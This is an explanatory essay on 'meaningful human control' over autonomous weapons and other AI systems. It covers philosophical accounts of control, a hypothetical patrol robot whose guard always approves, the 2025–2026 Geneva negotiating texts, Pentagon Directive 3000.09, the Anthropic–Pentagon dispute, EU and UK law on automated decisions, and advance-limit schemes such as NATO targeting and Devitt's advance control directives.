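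Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven fall between two camps in the weapons debate. Asaro and the legal scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell want a person to make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Roorda argued in 2016 that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's existing procedures for choosing targets and weapons, even when nobody takes part at the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can be in control from a distance, but they doubt that following the procedures is enough. A general would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether staff could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. Official procedures can require commanders to know all this without ensuring that they do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also thought that the robots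 of 2018 could not track the relevant reasons on a real battlefield, so they agreed with the critics that robots starting attacks unsupervised would not be under meaningful human control.

### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition leaves open whose reasons the system must respond to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human and relevant. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon can't comply with the law of war and uses it in an unlawful attack to gain an advantage. They accept that the weapon is under meaningful human control, because it responds to the commander's reasons. This kind of control makes it possible to blame the commander, but it doesn't make the attack any better.

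Veluwenkamp argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022) that a system must track normative reasons, which count for or against an action regardless of what anyone wants. On that reading the unlawful attack would seem to fail the tracking condition, since the commander had strong reasons not to launch it. Veluwenkamp also argues that the theory has a hidden commitment, because tracking can help settle who is responsible only if at least some reasons belong to particular people, in the way that parents have special reasons to look after their own children. Many consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, think instead that everyone has the same reasons to bring about the best outcome. A system that tracked those shared reasons would be equally connected to everyone, so tracking would not help identify who is responsible.

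Mecacci and Santoni de Sio consider cars that people and software take turns driving. A standard model in traffic psychology, which John Michon published in 1985, divides driving into strategic planning (where to go), tactical manoeuvres (when to overtake) and operational control (how far to turn the wheel). Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think a definition is too weak if it counts a car as under someone's control whenever it responds to them at any of these levels, because a passenger who enters a destination and falls asleep would then be in control of the car.

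They propose a "proximity scale", which orders reasons by how closely they influence what the system does. A driver's intention to brake is close to the car's behaviour. The aims of road designers and lawmakers are further away, but the car can still respond to them through signs, traffic lights and the rules of the road.

The scale sorts reasons but doesn't settle which should prevail. If a driver wants to break the speed limit and the car refuses, the car is responding to the lawmakers' reasons over the driver's. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that designers can't avoid such moral decisions. Requiring re-consent is one such decision, because the system won't act until a nearby person agrees, however strongly the rules favour the action. This makes sense if the approver knows something about the situation that the rule-makers could not have known. Otherwise it is hard to see why the approver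 should decide.

Sometimes the reasons don't settle what a system should do. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that such cases are a problem for both tracking and tracing. Suppose privacy favours leaving a door shut, safety favours opening it, and neither outweighs the other. A robot then tracks the reasons equally well whether it opens the door or leaves it shut. A person could at least choose and stand by the choice, which is a reason to have the system ask in these cases even if it handles clear ones well.

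### More control and less

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio prefer to call tracking and tracing "criteria", because designers can use them to assess how much control a system allows. Article 36 (2016) also treats control as a matter of degree. In its account, someone must judge whether the elements of control are together sufficient.

The elements are hard to add up because they have no common unit. Suppose one drone gives its operator excellent information but can't be recalled, while another can be recalled at any time but shows its operator almost nothing. A drone with both advantages would clearly be under more control than either, but ranking these two requires deciding how to weigh information against the ability to recall. Mathematically, the elements give only a partial order. One system is under more control than another if it does at least as well on every element and better on at least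 one. If each system does better on a different element, the definition doesn't rank them.

Article 36's own comparison, that a longer mission or a larger area means less control, holds only when the environments are equally complex. A commander may understand a large stretch of open sea better than a small piece of land.

For some purposes, it is enough to compare a person's control with their responsibility. *Meaningful human control*, the encyclopedia entry by Zgonnikov and Siebert, lists four properties that researchers have proposed as design goals. One is that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. By that standard, an approver who gets three seconds and a five-word description should bear little of the responsibility, and the firm must assign the rest to someone else.

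### Doubts about the term

With so many open questions, some writers doubt that the phrase is very useful. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) that its popularity hides a lack of agreement about what it requires. Crootof saw some value in a vague standard that many states could support, but wanted the existing law of war to limit how they interpret it. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose graded rules in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, but they also observe that states agree on keeping humans responsible for lethal decisions and that "this is, however, exactly where the international consensus stops".

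Scott Robbins complains more broadly in *The many meanings of meaningful human control* (2023) that people have come to use the term for quite different things as it has spread to new fields. In *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* (2023), Jovana Davidovic blames a failure to say what the control is for, since different purposes call for different institutions.

Article 36 reasonably answers the charge of vagueness by pointing out that replacing "meaningful" with "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would leave the same question open. According to Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, the United Nations group that discusses autonomous weapons now prefers "context-appropriate human judgment and control", partly because some states probably found the older phrase too political. The new wording supports Article 36's point, because it still does not specify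 how much control a given context requires. The many meanings of "meaningful human control" do little harm if people make clear which one they are using, as UNIDIR advised in 2014.

Wood objects to definitions that require a person to take part while the system is acting, because no fully autonomous system can satisfy them. Wood calls them "bans in disguise" because they present a prohibition as a condition for permissible use. The description is unfair to Article 36, which openly called for a treaty to prohibit such weapons. It applies better to people who adopt Article 36's definition without noticing that it implies a ban. Wood thinks people can control a system that nobody is watching if they set its limits beforehand and use it to carry out their own will.

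Wood also thinks that a system can be under meaningful human control without tracking moral reasons. A smart thermostat, for example, might learn to keep an office comfortable for its owner. If the owner wears a thick sweater one day, the thermostat lowers the temperature, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition may fall ill. The owner had a moral reason to keep the room warm, and the thermostat didn't respond to it. Wood insists that the owner was still in control of the thermostat and simply forgot about the colleague.

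Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer that the relevant reasons depend on the context. A self-driving car can be under control without being able to follow the law of war, and perhaps a thermostat likewise needs to respond only to its owner's wishes about temperature. This rescues the tracking condition, but it means that nobody can test for tracking until someone has specified the relevant reasons. Davidovic's advice to start from the purpose is useful here, because knowing the purpose makes it much easier to specify them.

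### A patrol robot that always hears yes

A hypothetical robot patrols an office building at night for a security firm. It may go through unlocked doors without asking. When its microphones pick up what could be a person in trouble behind a locked door, it asks a guard in a control room whether to force the door, and forces it only if the guard says yes. In two years it has asked 100 times, and the guard has said yes every time. Forcing a door is much less serious than an attack, but it can injure someone or expose private papers. The weapons definitions still make sense if "forced entry" replaces "attack".

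We can't tell from the guard's record alone whether the guard has control. If 1 request in 1,000 is mistaken, a guard who catches every mistake has a 90% chance of saying yes 100 times in a row. If 1 request in 20 is mistaken, that chance is about 0.6%, so the guard is almost certainly letting mistakes through. To apply the definitions, we also need more facts about the robot and the people around it. Here are three possible sets of facts.

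The guard sees a room number and the words "possible person in distress", and presses yes within three seconds. The robot often mistakes televisions for people. Its engineers know this but assume that the guard will check. The guard accepts responsibility for the doors but does not know that the robot makes this mistake.

*Careless guard.* The guard behaves the same way, but the robot is very good at telling people from televisions. The firm's manager understands the robot's limits and accepts responsibility for every door it breaks.

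*Faint voices.* The guard knows the robot's weaknesses, listens to the recording, checks who is in the building, and takes as long as necessary. All 100 of the robot's requests were well-founded. But to save money on repairs, the manager set the robot to ignore faint voices, so it never asks about anyone too weak to shout.

| Standard | Televisions | Careless guard | Faint voices |
|---|---|---|---|
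| Article 36 (2013) | No: the guard lacks information | No: the guard lacks information | Yes, for each entry |
| Roff and Moyes | No: the robot is also unreliable | No: the manager's general permission can't replace a judgement about each entry | Yes, for each entry |
| Horowitz and Scharre | No | Not by the guard; possibly by the manager | Yes, for each entry |
| Tracking | No: the robot responds to televisions | Yes | Yes for the manager's reasons, no for those of the people inside |
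| Tracing | No: nobody both knows the limits and accepts responsibility | Yes, to the manager | Yes, to the manager |

The standards agree about the televisions but disagree about the careless guard. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account implies that the guard's robot is under meaningful human control, although the request contributes nothing to that control, since the robot would behave the same if the manager removed the guard. If meaningful control requires a human judgement about each entry, the firm only appears to have it.

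The faint voices expose a weakness in the lists, which can be used to judge only the entries that the robot makes, and all of those are fine. The robot fails by staying silent when it ought to ask, which leaves no entry to examine. Tracking can reveal this failure because it also concerns what the robot would do if someone did need help, but only if the people behind the doors are among those whose reasons count. Veluwenkamp's dispute therefore matters in practice to whoever sets the trigger.

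Designers can therefore use the lists to check the request and the approver, and use tracking and tracing to check everything around them, including the trigger. How much a failure matters depends on the purpose. If the firm only wants fewer doors broken by mistake, it can accept the careless guard as long as the robot stays accurate. But if it has promised its tenants that a person will consider each entry beforehand, it has broken that promise 100 times.

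## Checking what law and policy require

Definitions of meaningful human control are not law, and few of the rules that developers and commanders must follow require a person to approve each action. No treaty requires someone to approve each attack by an autonomous weapon, and neither does the main American policy. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, because for one kind of system it requires two people to confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. Most rules instead require people to limit the system beforehand, understand it and be able to intervene.

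### The law that already applies to weapons

The law of war requires anyone who uses an autonomous weapon to attack only military targets, avoid attacks they expect to cause excessive harm to civilians, and take precautions to spare civilians. These duties determine whether an attack is lawful, but they don't specify who must approve it or when. A commander can comply without any contact with the weapon after launch if there is good reason to expect that its attacks will be lawful.

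Countries that have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, must also review whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon. This duty comes from Article 36, after which the campaign group is named. A developer must therefore supply evidence of how the weapon behaves, but the article doesn't require an approval step. The United States and Turkey haven't joined the treaty, though American policy requires its own legal reviews.

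### Limits in the Geneva draft

States have tried to agree on more specific rules in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons. Its 128 member states make decisions by consensus. Their delegations draft text in the Group of Governmental Experts, which met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to work on "elements" of a possible agreement.

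The December 2025 draft of the *Rolling text* on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS, 2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures that states "should" take to ensure it. One measure was to limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon could undertake by itself, so that the people responsible could anticipate and control its effects.

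Suppose a commander authorises a drone to attack armoured vehicles in a certain valley for two hours, with at most three engagements. The limit on targets rules out attacking a supply truck. The limits on area and time make the commander's information less likely to go out of date. The limit on engagements reduces the harm a repeated error can do. If the drone mistakes a kind of tractor for an armoured vehicle, it can attack three times at most. Without that limit, it could continue until it ran out of time or ammunition.

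One authorisation covers all three attacks, so the draft did not require separate approval for each. Its other measures included a responsible chain of command, a human assessment of the legal obligations, and a way to deactivate the weapon in time or have it disable itself.

### A clause that works like re-consent

Another measure was that states should ensure that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention". The drone may not attack a fourth vehicle, or any vehicle that has left the valley, unless a person changes the parameters. The clause thus has much the same effect as requiring the drone to ask for consent again when it reaches a limit, and not to attack if nobody answers. It also covered changes through real-time machine learning, so a weapon could not gradually learn a broader idea of what counts as a target.

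The word "significantly" is somewhat open to interpretation. A later draft used "substantially". The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, replaced it with "material" on 3 September because he found "substantially" unhelpfully ambiguous, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting. "Material" seems unlikely to help an engineer decide whether 200 metres beyond the valley is too far.

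The June draft was clearer about the human role, since it required a person to make or approve the change. But no version of the clause limits how broad the initial parameters can be, so a commander who authorises attacks on any military vehicle in a province until further notice will rarely have to authorise anything again.

Hours before the group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, Turkey put its understanding of paragraph 36(d) on record, according to a United Nations transcript. It said the paragraph allows a weapon to perform autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human has already authorised. It added that references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

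Turkey's reading of the clause is fair, because the clause only dealt with changes to the parameters. Navigation is also uncontroversial. Self-protection is more difficult, because a drone that destroys a radar tracking it may have attacked a target nobody selected. On Turkey's reading, that attack needs no fresh approval if the original parameters allowed self-protection. Turkey's statement does not bind other states, but it shows how a government could accept the clause and change little about its weapons.

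### What the adopted report left out

The adopted report may not contain the clause. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21 (한겨레21), compared the published report with the June draft and found that the clause and the limit on the number of engagements were both gone. Turkey's statement suggests that a clause on mission parameters was still in the text when the delegates broke off before the final session, which was due to begin at 7.30 p.m. If the magazine is right, they must have removed it in the last few hours. Anyone who wants to rely on the clause should check the adopted document, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

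| Subject | December 2025 draft | Report adopted on 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires | Prohibited | Prohibition deleted, according to 한겨레21 |
| Number of engagements | One of the limits that states should set | Deleted, according to 한겨레21 |
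| Changes to mission parameters | No significant change without human intervention | Deleted, according to 한겨레21 |
| Making or acquiring weapons that cannot comply with the law of war | States "shall refrain" | Deleted; the chair had already removed it on 3 September |

Delegations fought over the change in the first row, though it looks trivial. Pakistan had explained in 2025 that human judgement means deciding, for example, whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Human control means being able to put that judgement into effect, for example by starting or stopping an attack. Under these definitions, an approver who studies a target carefully but has no working way to refuse has judgement without control. Supporters of the old wording feared that "control and human judgement" would allow a machine to do the controlling. Human Rights Watch (2026) had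 urged delegates to attach the word "human" to both terms.

States also gave different reasons for deleting the prohibition on weapons with unforeseeable effects. The United States considered it redundant because another paragraph already said that these weapons may be used only in accordance with international law. Israel argued that the law requires reasonable efforts to assess the expected harm from the information available, but does not require anyone to foresee the effects of the weapon itself. These objections are hard to reconcile, because a paragraph that went beyond existing law would not be redundant. If it only repeated the law, keeping it would have done no harm. Austria said that the paragraph had long been in the draft without objection and fully reflected existing law.

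The words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable" disappeared too, according to 한겨레21. Russia, India and Israel had complained that terms such as "traceability" and "explainability" were unclear. A delegate from the University of Nottingham offered definitions, including one of traceability as recording and preserving a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that people could reconstruct them. Turkey objected that nobody can expect absolute predictability from a system that learns, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it. For an approver, the loss of these words may matter as much as the clause on mission parameters. Approval means little if the approver can't predict what it will lead to, and investigators need the records to find out what the approver saw.

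The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that the chair nevertheless called the report "a monumental result" when he presented it a week later. The report still contains a requirement of control and human judgement, with measures to carry it out, and a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, but still wanted to use the report as a basis for negotiations. The report is not a treaty, and Turkey accepted it on the understanding that it creates no new legal obligations.

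### Weapons that ask but don't have to

The report covers combinations of weapons and other components that can find, choose and attack a target with lethal results "without intervention by a human being operating the system", as quoted in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the EJIL: Talk! international law blog. The chair explained that the category depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. On that reading, a drone like the Altius, which could strike without human approval, would still be in the category even if its maker added an approval screen.

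Delegates also discussed weapons that people send against a "specific group of targets". The chair said this means a group, such as a particular formation, that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves. If they give the weapon only a category of targets and it picks objects within that category, the weapon still counts as autonomous. This doesn't settle the case of the drone swarm and the scattered tanks, because someone must still decide whether a lone tank two kilometres away belongs to the formation the brigade chose.

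EJIL: Talk! points out that the words "capable of" could also make a sensor count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it can feed information into an attack. In a military network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and a third unit may fire, and the roles can change from one attack to the next. A sensor might therefore need its own legal review, and a company that sells only image-analysis software may have to show more than it expects.

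### What states decided in November

The review conference of the convention met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 and did not agree to negotiate a treaty. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. States will decide only at the end of that period whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. A draft mandate from October, proposed by the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, had been more definite, with fifteen days of negotiations each year and a "draft protocol" by 2028 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

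The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing law of war already governs these weapons. In September, Russia had said that human control was important for complying with that law, but that each state should decide what form it takes. By that standard, a re-consent request, a veto arrangement and limits programmed before launch could all count as human control.

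Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign Stop Killer Robots, slightly overstates the support, since Jurist describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. The convention works by consensus, so a majority could not force a decision. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward".

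The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) sets out two rules that the ICRC wanted to add to the July draft of the report:

- a ban on autonomous weapons that people design or use to target human beings;
- a restriction to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars.

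The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon that targets people would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces and criminals. The second rule exists because some targets, unlike tanks, are military only for a time. An army may borrow a civilian bus to move soldiers and then return it, so that the bus is full of civilians when the weapon strikes.

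Neither rule would require anyone to approve individual attacks. A re-consent request could address the case of the bus by having someone check the bus again just before the strike, if they had current information. The ICRC's second rule would keep autonomous weapons away from buses altogether, so it would not depend on an approver paying attention.

The United States and China may have agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to this in Shenzhen, according to Voice of America (November 2026), but no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. "Involved" could also describe anything from approving each strike to signing an order the week before, so a developer can't test a system against it.

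### What the Pentagon requires

American policy is more concrete. Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" by the people who command and operate them. An American government paper from 2018 explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that people can exercise judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it manually.

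The directive covers everything from design to use, non-lethal as well as lethal force, and guided munitions that can select targets automatically, according to an excerpt in CNAS (2023), a commentary from the think tank Center for a New American Security. Sari (2026), in a paper on target selection, notes that the directive defines an operator as a person. A second piece of software therefore couldn't supply the operator's judgement.

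A developer must show through testing that the weapon works as intended in realistic conditions and completes engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If the weapon can't stay within those limits, it must either end the engagement or "obtain additional operator input before continuing". This is the closest American policy comes to a general re-consent rule, and it has been part of Pentagon policy in some form since 2012. Much like the Geneva clause, it takes effect at the limits of the commander's intentions. It doesn't require operator input on each target while the weapon stays within those limits.

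According to the US Congressional Research Service (2024), the directive also requires the interface to be "readily understandable to trained operators" so that they can make informed decisions. Commanders and operators also need training on what the system's autonomy can and can't do in realistic conditions. An approval screen that shows only a marker on a map would probably fail the interface requirement, even if the operator has to press a button for every strike.

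Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before the military fields them. A semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets that an operator has selected, is exempt from this review as long as it has no mode designed to work without the operator. This gives developers an incentive to include an approval step. But the exemption depends on whether the weapon needs the operator's selection, not on how often operators reject a target.

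The directive has drawn criticism but was still the reference point in July 2026, when Just Security argued for updating its definitions rather than replacing them. The directive is a policy that the Pentagon can change or waive, so a supplier who wants a firmer limit has to look elsewhere.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to secure such a limit by contract. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to give up two exclusions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons, but did not object to partially autonomous ones. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in March, and two courts ruled differently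 on whether the label could stand while the cases continued.

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who may decide which uses are allowed. The Pentagon held that a supplier should not be able to forbid what the law allows. Anthropic wanted a stricter rule because the law allows so much. But its exclusion of fully autonomous weapons would also have left a large gap. Amodei described these as weapons that take humans "out of the loop entirely". Read literally, this would permit a weapon if an officer approved every strike, even by reflex. A supplier that wants more human control than that has to write into the contract what the officer must know and how long they must have to decide.

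### Civilian law

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems that serve only military purposes. For civilian systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

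None of this generally requires approval before each action, except for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on such an identification unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though lawmakers may exempt police and border authorities where they consider two checks disproportionate. This rule is stricter than a re-consent request normally is, because the second person provides some protection if the first is careless. The legal requirement alone is not evidence that such oversight catches many errors in practice.

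Article 14 of the Act was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date to no later than December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and no later than August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Developers should check the current consolidated text for the date that applies to their product.

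Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as the refusal of a loan. It allows them only in certain cases, and the person affected can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. Under European regulators' guidance, a company cannot avoid these duties by having an employee click "approve" on every refusal. The human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

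The EU's highest court went further in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding about a loan, even when one of the lender's employees makes the final decision.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 uses a similar test, under which a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act allows more automated decisions than before, except where they rely on especially sensitive data such as health records. People can still obtain human intervention and challenge the result.

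These laws treat approval without review much as Roff and Moyes treat the person who presses "fire" on cue. If an employee approves everything without looking, the decision legally counts as the machine's, and the company owes the customer the same safeguards as if no employee had been involved. To rely on its approvers, a company has to show that they considered the case and could have decided otherwise, and a log of who clicked "yes" and when does not show either.

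## Setting limits in advance

The main alternative to asking for consent during a mission is to decide beforehand what the system may do. A commander or manager can then take days over the decision and consult experts, while someone approving a request during the mission may get only seconds. But the decision may be hours or months old by the time the system acts on it, and whoever made it had to imagine the situation instead of seeing it.

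### How NATO decides on a strike

Armed forces already make most of their decisions about a strike long before anyone releases a weapon. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, describes how NATO does this, drawing on its doctrine, on targeting courses and on conversations with more than fifty military practitioners. NATO's member states first decide to intervene, set political goals and approve broad sets of targets. The military process then has six phases:

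1. The commander turns the political goals into military tasks and sets restrictions, such as limits on civilian harm.
2. Staff analyse possible targets, check them and rank them in a list.
3. Specialists match each target with a suitable means, which need not be lethal.
4. The commander decides which forces will act.
5. Those forces plan and carry out the mission.
6. Staff assess the results.

The phases overlap, and people often return to earlier ones. People make decisions in all six, but only the fifth involves firing a weapon. By Ekelhof's account, intelligence staff arguably do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting work.

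In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), on the ICRC's law blog, Ekelhof describes a mission in which an F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of the civilian harm and a recommendation of weapons. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander have already approved the target. The pilot flies within range, the computer suggests the best moment to release the bomb, and the pilot presses the release switch. The bomb then steers itself to the coordinates by satellite. The pilot never sees the compound, gathers no intelligence about it and does no legal analysis. If the risk to civilians is low, the pilot often doesn't need to request approval in flight.

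This pilot looks a lot like the person Roff and Moyes describe, who presses "fire" when a computer gives the cue. Ekelhof thinks asking whether the pilot has meaningful control may be the wrong question, because control is spread across everyone who set the objectives, approved the target and chose the bomb. Ekelhof would instead ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls the critical decisions.

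Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* extends this argument back to the software. Engineers choose the data from which a weapon learns to recognise targets, and bad data can make it misidentify them systematically, even when an operator is watching. Commanders then decide whether to use the weapon, where and for how long. Operators can watch it and break off an attack, but they get tired, may trust the machine too much and can't always keep up with it. The article concludes that operators have, in some ways, the least control of anyone involved. Wood similarly holds that control depends on what Sean Welsh calls the "policy loop", in which people define a weapon's rules, as distinct from the "firing loop", in which the weapon follows them.

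Others think the end of the process matters most. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) think it is crucial to decide what control people keep when they last interact with a weapon before it uses force.

The F-16 example is good evidence that the person who presses the switch may contribute little, but weaker evidence that autonomous weapons can do without such a person, because staff had chosen that particular compound and it couldn't move. If a commander sends a weapon to look for tanks in a valley, the weapon picks out each vehicle after the last human decision, so nobody has checked it.

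Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, thinks that following NATO's targeting steps may often be enough to make autonomous weapons lawful. However, the law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that this duty concerns the actual person or object under attack, so nobody can complete it when activating a weapon that has yet to find its target. Some of the checking must then be done later, by the weapon or with the help of a person who is still available.

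Spreading control across many people also has a weakness. Suppose the intelligence about the compound is a week old, and families have since taken shelter there. The analysts, lawyers, commander and pilot may all do their jobs properly, each relying on the others, and still bomb the families. The pilot in Ekelhof's example had no newer information that could have revealed the mistake.

### Kwik's five steps

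Anyone who sets limits in advance needs to know which ones to set. In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Kwik (2022) collected proposals about human control published between 2013 and 2021. He arranged their common elements into a sequence that follows the person who decides to deploy the weapon, usually a commander.

In one of Wood's examples of the sequence, an anti-tank weapon uses radar, sound and ground vibrations to find its targets. It can reliably tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large farm machine.

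| Step | What the commander does | With the anti-tank weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Learns how the weapon works, what the area is like and how each affects the other | Finds out that the weapon confuses tanks with farm machinery, and where farmers are working |
| Choice of weapon | Decides whether to use it at all | Rejects it if tanks and tractors are likely to be in the same fields |
| Limits on context | Restricts the targets, area and time, or keeps a link to the weapon | Sends it out at night, away from building sites |
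| Prediction | Judges the likely effects from the earlier steps | Expects few civilian machines in the area, but not none |
| Accountability | Answers for these decisions | Takes the blame for using it beside a building site by day |

The order matters because each step depends on the ones before it. Kwik considers the choice of weapon the most powerful form of control, since a commander can always decide against a weapon that seems unsuitable. Kwik also thinks a commander who understands a weapon poorly can compensate by restricting it more tightly. Tighter restrictions compensate only partly, because a commander who has never heard about the confusion with tractors has no reason to keep the weapon away from farms.

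Time limits help even against problems that nobody has thought of. Kwik notes that failures and unintended consequences become more likely the longer a weapon is active. Suppose something unforeseen has a 1% chance of happening in any hour, independently of other hours. The chance of at least one such event in *t* hours is then 1 − 0.99^*t*, which is 1% for one hour, about 10% for ten hours and just over 50% for three days. For a long mission, the real risk is probably higher, because the hourly risk rises as the commander's information gets older.

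Kwik looked for points of agreement but found none on whether people must keep a live link to the weapon. Some writers insist that a person must take part in real time, while others deny that the law requires it. Kwik includes the link in the scheme but does not settle whether it is required. A re-consent request needs such a link, but a commander can set limits on targets, area and time without one.

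Kwik believes the scheme also closes the responsibility gap, because a commander who has gone through the steps knows what the weapon is likely to do and has caused the result by choosing the weapon and its limits. This argument is convincing when the commander was reckless, but less so when the commander took every reasonable care and the weapon still did something nobody could have predicted. Simpson and Müller would accept that nobody is to blame in that case, but Sparrow would not.

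### An advance directive for machines

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests that commanders write an "advance control directive" for systems that will operate when nobody can intervene. The idea is modelled on advance care directives, which patients have used since the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding or resuscitation, in case they later become unable to decide for themselves. Devitt argues only that any justified use of an autonomous weapon should have such a directive, not that these weapons should be used.

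A medical directive needs more than a yes or no on a form. It carries more legal weight if the patient was well informed and discussed it with medical experts over time, and misleading information can undermine it. Devitt applies the same standard to commanders. A commander whose staff present only the facts that favour a mission can't properly authorise it, even if the document records approval.

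Devitt leaves the details to each country but lists what a directive might contain:

- a description of the system, including its range, sensors and weaknesses;
- the terrain, weather and other conditions it needs;
- the missions it may carry out, and their limits;
- the legal obligations that apply;
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk;
- who is responsible for which functions, including those the manufacturer designed;
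- safety procedures;
- what to do with a damaged system and how to retrieve it;
- the records it must keep for a later review.

The directive includes the commander's attitude to risk because a good decision can depend on it. Devitt points out that it may be worth losing a small drone to get pictures of an enemy position, though a commander would be less willing to risk a person for them. The directive also has to cover things the system might fail to do. In another of Devitt's examples, an autonomous vessel comes across a stranded boat with Australian citizens aboard. Helping them might reveal the vessel's position, so the commander has to decide beforehand whether helping or staying hidden matters more.

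#### Rehearsal at human speed

Before signing, the commander rehearses the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They adjust the simulation's speed so that they can follow each decision and judge whether it is lawful and sensible. For example, a two-second exchange between a cyber defence system and an attacker takes ten minutes to watch at 1/300 of real speed, and a 90-day undersea patrol takes a little over two hours at 1,000 times real speed. The team can try different conditions, change the limits and run the mission again.

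This is an advantage over a live request, since the commander can see what approval would lead to and then withdraw it. Devitt describes a war-gaming tool that deliberately corrupts sensor readings and delays messages, which could show how a plan fails when the information is bad. The tool still needed more development when Devitt wrote, and like any simulation, it can't include events that its designers didn't think of.

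#### The commander's signature

Commanding officers approve and sign the finished directive before the operation. Devitt wants the officer who prepares and signs it to know the system thoroughly. More senior commanders need only a summary of the main decision points, though they accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment. Devitt considers having a team share the responsibility instead, but thinks acts of war are political and that other countries must be able to connect them to particular people.

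Champagne and Tonkens's "blank check" also requires a signature, but one that covers whatever the robots do. Devitt's signatory approves a specified set of acts after watching the system perform them. If the rehearsal is thorough, this person could meet the tracing condition, because they understand the system and accept responsibility for it.

The signature could still become a formality. Devitt expects the first directive for a new weapon to take a lot of work, and wants armed forces to build a library of documents so that later directives take less. A commander who receives the twentieth version of a familiar document may sign it without reading it carefully, as people often do with terms of service.

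### When the plan doesn't fit

Devitt raises the serious objection that advance care directives, the model for the proposal, often don't work. They have helped some people, including dementia patients and elderly New Yorkers during the COVID-19 pandemic, but Devitt cites much evidence that they fail to improve the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition can change quickly, and no conversation covers every combination of illnesses, treatments and prognoses. Conflict is also confusing and unpredictable, so commanders may do no better at setting limits in advance.

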